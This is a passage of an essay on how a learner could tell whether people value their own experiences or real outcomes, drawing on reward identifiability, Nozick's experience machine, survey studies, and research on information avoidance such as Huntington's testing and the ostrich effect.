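Economists who study *dynamic discrete choice*, meaning sequences of decisions between a few options, knew about this gap before machine learning researchers did. Kang proves that their model and the noisy-choice model give the same choice probabilities, so economists have the same trouble recovering rewards. Rawat and Rust explain that this happens because a person's choice probabilities fix the differences in long-run value between the actions available in each state, but not the values themselves. In the daughter's case, four states and two actions make eight rewards to find, with only four independent choice probabilities to find them from.

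Setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability always gives a reward function that fits. For the daughter, the rewards are about −0.31 for visiting and −1.31 for staying at home. They reproduce her behaviour exactly without referring to her father or her peace of mind, and they would fit equally well if she just liked driving on Sundays.

To solve this problem, economists often assume that they know the reward of one *anchor* action in every state. In the daughter's case, that leaves four unknown rewards and four probabilities, so the rewards can be calculated. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. For example, an economist who sets the reward for staying at home to zero in all four states assumes that, in weeks when she stays at home, the daughter doesn't mind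 whether her father is ill.

Economists accept such assumptions in order to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust's example is a cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars, which had hardly varied in the past. Some of these predictions are reliable even when the estimated rewards are not. If a rise in petrol prices made the drive cost the daughter 0.4, a visit would be worth as much as staying at home on both hypotheses, and she would go half the time. A researcher could predict this without knowing what she wants, but would need to know that to predict whether she would accept the company's offer.

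Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study a related problem with artificial agents. An observer knows an AI system's objective but not its internal model of cause and effect. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Its internal model correctly predicts the effects of both treatments on its usual patients. Doctors consider using it for patients on a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, the first treatment works for 80% of the new patients and the second for 20%. Under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%, so the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

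Behaviour still narrows the possibilities. Before seeing any data, the observer knows only that the system's estimate of the first treatment's advantage over the second lies between −1 and 1. The data narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the system in more environments can narrow it further. If the observer knows that something has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

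They also consider a system that pursues its own stand-in for the patient's health, which is closer to the daughter's case. Suppose the stand-in agrees at least 90% of the time when the official marker indicates health. The range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the range returns to the full −1 to 1. The daughter's belief about her father is such a stand-in, and an even better one in ordinary weeks. But an observer who knows that her belief is usually right still doesn't know what she would do if it were wrong.

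### Adding up the evidence

By Bayes' rule, each choice multiplies a learner's odds by how much more likely the choice was on one hypothesis than on the other. Her choice on an ordinary Sunday is equally likely on both, so it multiplies the odds by 1, and a learner that starts at 1:1 is still at 1:1 after 10,000 such choices. The learner could use those choices to estimate very accurately how much she values a visit, but not to tell whether she values the experience or the real outcome.

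A single choice can provide more evidence than a week of ordinary ones if the two hypotheses predict different decisions. Suppose the daughter understands the company's offer and would turn it down with probability 0.9 under the outcome-based hypothesis and 0.1 under the experience-based one. If the odds start even and she turns it down, they move to 9:1 in favour of the outcome-based hypothesis.

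She may have had other reasons, though. Perhaps she dislikes change, and would have turned down almost anything new. Suppose there is an even chance that she is like this, and that if she is, she refuses with probability 0.9 whatever she wants for her father. The ratio becomes

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8,

so the odds are only 1.8:1. Making her the same offer again is not much use. If her dislike of change is a lasting trait, a second refusal brings the odds to about 1.98:1, and no number of refusals can take them past 2:1. A learner needs choices in which the confound would push her in a different direction.

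There are two kinds of separating case, and dislike of change affects them in opposite ways. The company offers the daughter experience without outcome, since she would believe that her father was well but he would be no better off. The other kind offers outcome without experience. Suppose she is seriously ill and, by giving up 0.2, can arrange care that will begin only after her death and will raise her father's chance of being well from 0.5 to 0.9. On the outcome-based hypothesis, arranging the care is worth 0.7 to her and doing nothing is worth 0.5. On the experience-based hypothesis, she would give up 0.2 and get nothing in return unless she enjoys thinking about the result beforehand, because she will never know about it.

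If she dislikes change, she will tend to refuse the company, which makes her look as if she cares about outcomes. She will also tend to leave the care unarranged, which makes her look as if she cares only about experience. Now suppose she refuses the company and arranges the care. Give the second choice a probability of 0.9 on the outcome-based hypothesis, 0.1 on the experience-based one, and 0.1 on either if she dislikes change. The two choices together give

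(0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.45 / 0.05 = 9,

or odds of 9:1, even though the learner still began with an even chance that she dislikes change. Other confounds are harder to cancel. A woman who wants to think of herself as a good daughter would also refuse the company and arrange the care, and that is a want about her own experience.

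## Offers of a good experience without the real thing

The company in the last example offered to deceive the daughter only about her father's health. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that would deceive people about everything. Neuropsychologists would stimulate a person's brain so that she thought and felt she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she was actually floating in a tank. She would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Nozick asked whether his readers would plug in for life, and expected them to refuse.

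Nozick tried to remove the easy excuses for refusing the experience machine. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them, and he tells readers to ignore who would service the machines. In a second version, from 1989, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machine, the stay lasts for the rest of the person's life, and she forgets having agreed to it. She can even have a random device choose some of her experiences, so that life inside the machine stays uncertain.

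The experience-based hypothesis predicts that people will plug into the machine, and the outcome-based hypothesis predicts that they will refuse. Suppose that a life in the machine scores 1 for experience and 0 for real outcomes, and that an ordinary life scores 0.6 for each. If someone puts weight w on experience and 1 − w on real outcomes, the machine scores w overall and the ordinary life scores 0.6, so she should refuse whenever w is below 0.6. As with the company's offer, someone who refuses may still put a large weight on experience. Nozick recognized this possibility. He wondered whether happiness might be most of what matters even if it is not everything, and asked how anyone could estimate the percentages.

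Nozick thought people would refuse because they want to do things and not just feel that they have done them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build. He then imagined machines that would meet some of these objections. One, the result machine, produces in the world any result its user would have produced. It would look after the daughter's father exactly as well as she does. If she still turned it down, she would seem to want to look after him herself. An outcome-based reward function can include that want, because who brought the pills is a fact about the world, but a designer who counted only the father's health as an outcome would miss it.

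In 1989 Nozick also asked his readers to imagine their children living very happy lives full of deceptions they would never detect. Critics and friends only pretend to admire a son's work, and his apparently faithful partner has secret affairs. Nozick thought few parents would call this a wonderful life. The son enjoys the admiration because he believes in it, and he wants it to be real. A pleasant feeling of being in touch with reality wouldn't give him that, since the machine could supply the feeling too. Nozick added that a machine giving everyone a shared illusion might be less objectionable, but he still objected to it.

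Philosophers have mainly used the machine to attack *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure makes a person's life go well for them. This is a claim about what is good for people, and Nozick held that contact with reality matters whether or not anyone desires it. In several of the surveys, researchers follow the philosophers and ask what would be best for someone. A woman could answer that the machine would be best for her and still not want to enter it. The researchers also tell people to ignore the effects on family and friends, which removes the daughter's main reason for refusing.

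### Distrust of the machine

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred to stay in reality. The students also explained their choices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who refused rejected part of the story, as people do when they worry that the machine might break down. Weijers judged that 10% exaggerated part of it, for example by finding the machine scary or unnatural.

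Without these two groups, about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances remain, so 74% would still refuse. If people gave their real reasons, which Weijers admits they may not have, distrust of the machine explains only a small part of the result. Some of the discounted answers were also fair. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own grounds for refusing it.

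Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested whether professional philosophers are better than laypeople at accepting such a story as told, and found that they were not. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople had imagined the case wrongly in one of these ways. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople across versions of the story.

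Some of the philosophers had broken the rules by thinking of other people. One could not ignore a husband and son, and another said that a girlfriend would be sad. If the question is what would be good for the philosopher alone, these answers miss the point. But they are useful evidence about wants, because someone who won't leave a son behind may well have an outcome-based want about him. Nozick's answer, that the son can plug in too, may not help if the parent wants the son to have a real life. (The parent may also just expect to feel guilty.)

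Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven made the offer less strange by replacing the machine with a pill. In their 2018 study, 29% of people accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, 53% accepted a pill that would give them pleasant experiences, and 89% accepted a pill that would improve their general functioning. The pills remove the tank, the electrodes and the loss of real relationships, but they also remove most of the conflict between experience and outcome. If the daughter took the experience pill, she would still visit her real father and know how he was.

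The refusals are therefore more interesting than the acceptances. Someone with a purely experience-based reward function should want the experience pill, unless she worries about side effects or dislikes taking drugs, yet 47% turned it down. Nozick would say that people want their emotions to fit the facts. The daughter, for example, wouldn't want to feel cheerful while her father was dying. The functioning pill doesn't help separate the hypotheses, because a more capable person can expect both better experiences and better outcomes.

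### Dislike of change

Plugging in would mean giving up one's whole life at once, and people are reluctant to give up much smaller things. *Status quo bias* is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% swapped when given the chance. In another study, 60% of electricity customers with an expensive, reliable service wanted to keep it, as did 58% of customers with a cheaper, less reliable one. Only 6% of each group wanted the other group's service.

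In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question. He asked 72 students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine all along and could now leave. Each of three groups of 24 heard something different about life outside. The table compares their choices with the predictions of the two hypotheses.

| Life outside the machine | Experience-based prediction | Outcome-based prediction | Students who chose to leave |
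|---|---|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | Stay | Depends on how bad prison is as an outcome | 13% |
| No description | Depends on what they imagine | Leave | 54% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | Leave, if life there is more pleasant | Leave | 50% |

The last row is the most surprising. A rich artist's life in Monaco is real and probably very enjoyable, so both hypotheses predict that people would leave for it, but half of the students preferred to stay. De Brigard concluded that attachment to the life they already had influenced them. He argued that the same attachment explains why people refuse Nozick's machine, in which case their refusal isn't evidence that they value reality.

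The figures better fit a weaker conclusion, that dislike of change explains many refusals to enter the machine but not most of them. Suppose there are only three kinds of people: those who always choose reality, those who always choose the machine, and those who always stay where they are. The first and third kinds would refuse to enter the machine, and 84% refused in Weijers's survey. Only the first kind would leave it, and 54% chose to leave in De Brigard's group with no description. On these assumptions, 54% of people would always choose reality, 16% would always choose the machine and 30% would stay where they are. The estimate is rough, because the two samples were different and, with only 24 students, the 54% could easily be 20 points too high or too low.

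A team repeated De Brigard's study in 2018 and got the same main result, according to FORRT's *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, an entry in an online record of replications. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but the replication can't show whether the students stayed because they disliked change or for another reason that fits the stories.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that De Brigard's version reverses the bias rather than removing it. The machine becomes the status quo, so dislike of change now counts against choosing reality. Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger named Boris. Without knowing it, Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose between the machine and reality for good, and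 he will not remember choosing. About 55% of the 77 students who read this story said that the machine would be better for him.

This is about 40 points more than the 16% who accepted Nozick's original offer, but the new story differs from the old one in several ways. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes 16 points to rewriting the offer to reduce irrelevant factors, 12 to asking about a stranger, and another 12 to splitting the stranger's past evenly. Only the last step changes the status quo and nothing else. An earlier run gave almost the same result for that step, with 60% of 124 students choosing the machine for a stranger with a divided past and 48% of 93 choosing it for an ordinary stranger.

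Löhr notes that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it. They may be less biased about a stranger, or they may know what they want for themselves but not what the stranger wants, and so recommend happiness as a safe guess. A learner would have to know which explanation is correct to work out what the students wanted for themselves from their answers about Boris.

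### Losing the people one knows

Basil Smith, another philosopher, thought De Brigard's students might have had a good reason to stay. Leaving the machine would mean losing everyone they knew, and wanting to keep one's relationships is not a bias. Smith also criticised De Brigard for using small groups and leaving out details of how he ran the study. Smith tested a similar story on a more varied sample in two countries, with extra emphasis on having to start life again outside. In his test, 71% chose to stay, compared with 59% in De Brigard's closest version. Weijers thinks the extra emphasis explains most of the difference.

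If Smith is right, the students who stayed are hard to classify. When they chose, they knew their friends were simulated, unless they assumed the friends were plugged in too. Wanting to keep simulated friends looks like wanting the experience of friendship. But the students may have felt that these were the people they loved, whatever they were made of, in which case they wanted something outside their own experience. A learner couldn't tell which the students wanted without knowing what they believed their friends were. The same difficulty arises with ghosts in the essay on the pointers problem.

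Weijers tested the importance of relationships directly. He asked 140 American adults recruited online to consider a permanent place in a machine that would give them enhanced versions of their favourite people but no contact with anyone real. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. A second group of 101 read the same offer but were also told that all their family, friends and dependents had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

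The loss of real relationships therefore seems to account for many of the refusals. But the experience-based hypothesis also predicts the drop in refusals, since reality would be lonely once everyone had gone. The addition may also have made the machine seem safer or more normal, because everyone the participants trusted had chosen it. The 32% who still refused are better evidence for outcome-based wants, because they turned down a much more enjoyable life when they had no relationships left to protect. However, they may have refused because they disliked change.

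Weijers also found that people who had felt more depressed in the past week were more likely to accept the first offer. They may care about reality as much as others do but have worse everyday experiences. If a person's ordinary life scored 0.3 for experience instead of 0.6, and still 0.6 for outcomes, she should accept the machine whenever w was above about 0.46, rather than above 0.6. Weijers cautions that the analysis looked at many personal traits without correcting for their number, so some of the links may be due to chance.

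De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, restates the case against Nozick and adds risk aversion as a confound separate from status quo bias. Someone willing to change her life might still refuse to exchange it for one she knew little about. De Brigard also discusses Second Life, an online virtual world where people find meaning and fulfilment. But its users know the world is virtual, and many of the people they meet there are real. A friendship between users can be as real as one between pen friends, so their enjoyment doesn't show that they would accept a friend who did not exist.

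### When happiness is equal

Rowland's main objection to Weijers is that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so people who chose it for him might value reality and still think that so much extra happiness was worth more. On the scale used earlier, these people would have a w between 0.6 and 1. De Brigard's results support this, since far more students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

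Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 (90%) said he should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed, against the instructions, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The new version removes the trade-off between happiness and real life, and its instructions address malfunction and dislike of change as far as instructions can.

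But equal happiness makes the test very easy to pass. If both lives score 0.6 for experience and only the real one scores 0.6 for outcomes, the machine is worth 0.6w and reality 0.6. Someone who put 99% of the weight on experience would still choose reality, by a margin of 0.006. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) similarly object in *Freebie Problem* that anyone not completely certain that only experience matters should choose the real life to be safe, because they lose nothing by it. The form also had no box for people who thought the two lives equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference, and that most wrote about reality mattering in itself.

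The objection damages an argument about hedonism more than one about wants. If the daughter chose reality for herself because it might be better in some way she would never feel, she would already care about something besides experience. Rowland's survey can't show how much people care about things besides experience, and a machine would need that information before trading them against experience. Weijers and Nicholls suggest asking people to rate two finished lives from 1 to 10, one very happy in a machine and one only slightly happy in reality. This would bring back the trade-off and allow ties, but people would still be rating what was good for somebody else.

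In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Kelly Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives constant, drug-like bliss without a simulated world, and asked whether people should want to bring it about. Only 5.3% said yes. But someone who wanted only experiences might also say no if she wanted varied ones. Participants were also making a moral judgement about everyone's future, which may differ from what they wanted for themselves.

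### Refusing in order to feel better

Even if the machine were perfect, a person might refuse it just to avoid the bad feeling of agreeing to a lifetime of illusion. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the preference for reality is itself a way of seeking pleasure. If he is right, someone could refuse the machine and still have a reward function based only on experience.

Nozick asked how a few moments of distress could matter compared with a lifetime of bliss. Forty years at 16 waking hours a day is about 234,000 hours. If the machine made each of those hours slightly better, an hour of distress beforehand would outweigh the total gain only if it were more than 234,000 times as bad as the improvement in a single hour was good. So someone who believes the offer and still refuses is almost certainly not choosing the option with the best total future experience.

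The daughter may be short-sighted, however. People put off going to the dentist, and some never visit a country they would love because they are afraid of flying. If she gave her future feelings very little weight, a bad moment now could outweigh forty good years. If this explains her refusal, she should also tend to refuse other long-term benefits that begin with a bad moment, and she should accept the machine if a sedative made the decision painless. On the outcome-based hypothesis, she would keep refusing however calm she was.

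Nobody seems to have tried the sedative, but the Boris surveys offer some indirect evidence. People choosing for a stranger should feel less dread, because they don't have to imagine entering the tank themselves. The machine was 12 points more popular when people chose for a stranger than when they chose for themselves, as one would expect if dread explained some of the refusals. Yet even after Weijers had neutralised the status quo, about 45% still chose reality for Boris. They may have felt uneasy about recommending an illusion, but that unease is much weaker than the fear of entering one for life.

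The most extreme version of the reply is that whatever a person chooses must have felt better to choose. This fits acceptance as well as refusal, so no evidence could refute it and no choice can support it. It also doesn't explain why choosing the machine should feel bad. According to Nozick, people dislike the thought of an illusion because they want their lives to be real. This is plausible but not certain, since people can dread things they have no reason to avoid, such as standing on a glass floor they know will hold them.

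The cause of the dread would matter a great deal to a machine acting on the daughter's behalf. If she refuses only because choosing feels bad, the machine should plug her in while she is asleep. If she refuses because she wants a real life with her real father, this would be one of the worst things it could do to her. It can't settle the question by asking permission first, because saying no might be another way of avoiding a bad feeling. (She might also refuse out of bias or for good reasons, and her refusal would look the same.)

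### Choosing what makes one less happy

People can answer questions about jobs more reliably than questions about tanks. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) asked roughly 2,700 people which option they would choose in everyday decisions and which they thought would make them happier. One decision was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but allowed only six.

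The two answers agreed about 83% of the time, and the differences followed a pattern. People's choices also depended on which option they expected to give them more purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status, even after the researchers allowed for their own expected happiness.

This method avoids several problems with Nozick's machine. Nobody has to trust an imaginary technology, and since both jobs would be new, dislike of change doesn't clearly favour either. It also addresses the far-sighted form of Silverstein's reply, because people themselves say which option they expect to make them happier. If happiness were all they wanted, they should always choose that option, apart from mistakes.

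But a sense of purpose and a feeling of control are experiences, just as happiness is, so a person who gave up some happiness for them could still have an experience-based reward function. A happier family is more plausibly a real outcome. Even so, someone who took a job for her family's sake would normally see that they were happier, so her choice would fit both hypotheses, like the daughter's ordinary Sundays. The study is good evidence that a learner shouldn't treat people's expected happiness as a complete measure of what they want, but it doesn't show that they want anything outside their own experience.

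The 83% agreement is equally inconclusive, because a woman who wants her children to do well will usually expect to be happier if they do.

### Sympathy from nobody

A sympathetic message from an AI is like a small experience machine, because it offers the experience of being understood, possibly without anyone understanding. For *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described emotional situations in their lives and received supportive replies. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs.

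People who thought a human had replied found the message more empathic and supportive than people who thought an AI had, and reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The gap came mostly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that a human had used AI to help write the reply also found it less empathic, although nobody had suggested this. When people could have an immediate reply from an AI or wait for one from a human, many preferred to wait.

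The same words felt better to people when they seemed to come from a human, so someone who wanted only to feel supported would also have reason to wait for a human's reply instead of taking an AI's at once. Choosing to wait therefore doesn't show that people wanted a real person to care about them. Suppose a reply gives someone 0.8 units of good feeling if she believes a human wrote it and 0.6 if she believes an AI did, and that waiting takes away 0.1. She gets 0.7 by waiting and 0.6 by taking the AI's reply, so the experience-based hypothesis predicts that she will wait.

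A longer delay could separate the hypotheses. If waiting reduced the value of the human reply as an experience by 0.3, to 0.5, the experience-based hypothesis would predict that she takes the AI's reply. If she still waited, she would probably place some value on the human's actual attention. Researchers would need to know how much better she expected the human reply to feel and how unpleasant she expected the wait to be. They could find out by asking both of Benjamin and colleagues' questions: which reply she would choose, and which she thought would leave her feeling better overall.

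Even without labels, she would remember when she had chosen a human reply and believe that a human wrote it. To prevent this, researchers could ask her to make several dozen such choices and send the unlabelled replies many months later, when she could no longer remember which kind she had chosen for which problem. She would then have little reason to expect the human replies to feel better, provided both kinds were equally well written. If she still gave something up to get human replies, the experience of reading them could hardly be the reason, though she might have enjoyed knowing, as she chose, that a person would read what she had written.

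## Choosing not to find out

Even without an experience machine, anyone can protect a comfortable belief by not checking it. Suppose the daughter's father has had a hospital scan, and the letter with the result is on her kitchen table. She can easily open it, or she can leave it closed.

She thinks there is a 20% chance that something is wrong with him. If she knew, she could arrange an operation. On the outcome-based hypothesis, she values the four possible results like this:

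| | Nothing is wrong | Something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She does nothing | 1 | 0 |
| She arranges an operation | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If she leaves the letter closed, doing nothing is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Arranging an operation just in case is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76, so she does nothing. If she opens the letter, she can arrange the operation only when he needs it, which is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, or 0.12 more than leaving the letter closed.

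The daughter wouldn't lose by opening the letter, even if the numbers were different. Whatever result she reads, she can still do what she would have done without it, so at worst the information is useless. Someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to avoid it. If the daughter leaves the letter closed, that suggests she values her beliefs or feelings in themselves.

This argument assumes that she reasons well and trusts herself to act sensibly on the news, that nobody will treat her differently for having it, and that looking takes no effort. Each assumption is false for some people, who may therefore refuse information for reasons unrelated to their feelings. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein argue in *Information Avoidance* that people can still have an incentive to avoid information that is useful, free and of no strategic importance.

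### Putting a value on beliefs

The experience-based hypothesis doesn't automatically predict that she will leave the letter closed. If her peace of mind is proportional to her confidence, looking doesn't lower it on average, just as with the weekly reports. She will also be happier later if an operation saves her father, so she should open the letter.

The result is different if bad news hurts more than good news helps. Let q be her confidence that nothing is wrong, and let her peace of mind be √q. While the letter is closed, her peace of mind is √0.8, or about 0.894. If she opens it, her peace of mind becomes 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The average is 0.8, so opening the letter lowers her expected peace of mind by about 0.094. On the mixed hypothesis, with weight w on peace of mind, she leaves the letter closed when 0.094w is greater than 0.12(1 − w), or when w is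 above about 0.56.

If her peace of mind were q² instead, she would want to open the letter even if she could do nothing about the result. So leaving it closed is evidence that she values her beliefs, but opening it isn't evidence that she doesn't value them.

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, added feelings like these to economists' standard theory of choice under risk, in which a person weighs each possible prize by its probability. In their 1997 draft, the prizes include feelings about living with uncertainty.

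Caplin and Leahy show that anticipatory feelings can make people change their plans. For example, a saver might plan to hold safe bonds next year because the plan helps her sleep this year. When next year comes, she has already had the sleep and may prefer shares. A learner that ignored anticipation might treat this reversal as an error.

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, tested how much a model of this kind can explain people's odd attitudes to information. The person in their model updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the source of information that will give her the most valuable beliefs on average. Eliaz and Spiegler show that the model has several shortcomings in explaining these attitudes as long as it keeps Bayes' rule.

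The daughter's choice also cannot fully identify how her peace of mind depends on q, her confidence that her father is well. By Bayes' rule, the average of q is the same whether or not she opens the letter, so adding any multiple of q to her peace of mind doesn't change her choice. Suppose her peace of mind is √q − 2q. Its average is then −0.706 if she leaves the letter closed and −0.8 if she opens it, so opening the letter still lowers it by 0.094. But with this function, she would rather be sure that her father is ill (0) than sure that he is well (−1).

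No number of letters, however accurate or vague, could show which of these women she is. Whether she wants the company's false reassurance could show this, because the reassurance would raise her average confidence. The first woman would want it for her peace of mind, and the second would not.

Economists who build these models know that testing them is a problem. Caplin (2011) recalled in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory* that he started from the purely conceptual point that psychological forces affect decisions, then became "obsessed with testability".

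### The test for Huntington's disease

Some people face a choice very like the daughter's, but about their own health. Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited disorder that damages movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. A person with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the genetic fault, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show with certainty whether they have it.

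*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) used a ten-year study of 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the test when they joined. About every nine months they answered questions about their lives and beliefs, and an investigator examined them for signs of the disease without telling them the result.

Only about 7% took the test during the study, and about 5% did so before they had signs or symptoms. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, and consultations might have doubled the cost. That is a low price for information that could affect when someone retires or has children.

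Those who remained untested were also far too optimistic about their risk. People with few signs of the disease put their risk at about 40%, close to the true figure of 50%. But as the true risk rose towards 100%, the average estimate rose to only just over 50%. Even when the investigator was at least 99% confident from people's signs that they had the disease, 11% of them believed there was no chance that they carried the fault.

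People who knew they carried the fault were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't. The two groups also differed in divorce, pregnancy, finances and recreation. Untested people mostly behaved like those who knew they didn't carry the fault, although the untested people with the strongest symptoms may have been slightly more likely to retire.

Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which untested people can choose what to believe but must act on it. Being healthy with the right plans is worth 1, and being ill with the right plans is worth 0. Someone who is ill but planned for a healthy life loses a further Ω. Feelings beforehand have weight δ, compared with a weight of 1 on what happens later. For a person with risk p who would otherwise act as if healthy, a free test is worth

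p(Ω − δ).

The test lets people at risk make better plans if they are ill, but it takes away the pleasure of expecting to be well. With a risk of 0.5 and Ω at 0.5, the test is worth 0.25 to someone who gives no weight to anticipation (δ = 0), but only 0.05 to someone with δ = 0.4. A slight inconvenience could put that person off. Anyone with δ above 0.5 would refuse the test even if it were free.

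The model fits two other findings. In the model, when δ is below Ω, the test is worth more to people at higher risk, and people were more likely to take it as their symptoms got worse. People who are certain they have the disease have no hopeful belief left to protect, so they should be willing to confirm it if they need proof, for example for a disability claim. In another group of patients, 75% of those who noticed symptoms before being tested later took a test.

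But the refusals don't show that people give anticipation a large weight. Without a cure, the test may not be very useful. If making the wrong plans is a tenth as bad as being ill, anyone with δ above 0.1 would refuse a free test. A δ of 0.1 puts a weight of about 9% on feelings beforehand and 91% on what happens later.

The person will also experience what happens later. Someone who retires too late will have to live with the result, so the trade-off in the model is mostly between an earlier experience and a later one. The model can't show how much weight people give to facts they will never discover.

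### Insurers, delay and mistrust

Some people may have refused the test because they feared an insurer would deny them cover. In the United States, many who take it pay for it themselves, probably to keep the result private. Canada has national health care and a national disability plan, so the fear of being denied cover should be much weaker there. Yet only about 7% of the Canadians in the study took the test before they had symptoms, compared with about 5% of the Americans. The two countries differ in other ways, but insurance doesn't seem to be the main reason people refuse.

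The participants' answers are consistent with this. About 60% said that preferring to live with uncertainty was an important reason for not taking the test, while only 20% said the same of the cost and 8% of the time it takes.

People also put off many things that would benefit them, such as sorting out their pensions. Procrastination could explain why few people took the test, but Oster and colleagues point out that it wouldn't explain why they were overoptimistic about their risk. The disease can impair thinking, which might explain some of the optimism, but even people with mild signs failed to adjust their beliefs as their symptoms grew. Even if they sincerely thought their risk was 40%, they had good reason to find out.

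The evidence from other medical tests is more mixed. In *One in three people avoid information about their own health*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports on a 2025 meta-analysis by Offer and colleagues and recommends tackling information overload, mistrust of the health system and stigma. Someone who cared only about outcomes could reasonably avoid a test that she didn't trust, or one that might lead her neighbours to shun her. Oster and colleagues also cite a study by Thornton in Malawi, in which 20% of people did not collect their HIV results, possibly because of stigma. Cost can't explain their choice, because they would have been paid to collect the results.

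### Investors in falling markets

The *ostrich effect* is the tendency to avoid information that one expects to be unpleasant. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, looked for it in how often people checked their investments online. When the stock market falls, an investor can guess that her savings have fallen too, but she won't know by how much until she logs in.

The Swedish data covered a state pension scheme from 2002 to 2004. People logged in about 10,900 times a day on average, and the researchers subtracted the roughly 1,100 times someone changed their investments. For each extra 1% the stock index stood above its average for the previous four days, people checked their accounts 120 to 140 more times, an increase of just over 1%. This result was statistically strong in only one of the two main analyses.

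The effect was clearer among customers of Vanguard, an American investment company, between 2006 and 2008. Together they logged in about 417,000 times a day, and an extra 1% on the index added 18,000 to 23,000 logins, or about 5%. The researchers had no count of these customers' trades, so they used market-wide trading volume to account for people who logged in to trade.

If investors wanted information only to trade, they should have looked most often after large movements in either direction. Karlsson and colleagues also considered whether eager buyers might be logging in and pushing prices up. In Sweden, however, checking was still correlated with the index after they controlled for trades (0.35), while trades had almost no correlation with the index after they controlled for checking (0.04).

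Newspapers may write more about the stock market when it is rising, which would remind people to check their investments. Karlsson and colleagues knew of no evidence that newspapers do this, and suggested that if they do, it may be because readers prefer good news.

Self-control is harder to rule out. An investor who knows she panics might avoid checking her account so that she doesn't sell at the worst moment. She would be protecting her actual savings, as the outcome-based hypothesis predicts. But in daily totals, she would look the same as someone who only wants to avoid feeling bad.

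The totals also hide large differences between people. In *The Ostrich Effect*, Loewenstein, Seppi and colleagues followed individual accounts for two years and found some "ostriches", who put off looking, and some investors with the opposite habit. In any case, a pension saver loses almost nothing by waiting a few days to look. Even if she gave her experience very little weight, that would be enough to stop her looking, so the effect can't show that she gives it a lot.

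### Not knowing whether one has harmed someone

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang devised an experiment in 2007 in which people could avoid learning how their choices affected someone else. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, describe it and the many later versions. A participant chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. Another person's payment depends on which of two situations they are in:

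| | Their interests conflict | Their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for her, $1 for the other person | $6 for her, $5 for the other person |
| Option B | $5 for her, $5 for the other person | $5 for her, $1 for the other person |

She doesn't know which situation applies, but she can find out for free by clicking a button. In the original experiment, 44% chose without clicking.

Suppose a participant values a dollar for the other person as much as 50 cents for herself, and thinks the two situations are equally likely. If she doesn't look, A is worth 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5 to her and B is worth 6.5, so she takes A. If she looks, she can take B when their interests conflict, which is worth 7.5, and A when they agree, which is worth 8.5. The average is 8, so looking is worth 50 cents to her.

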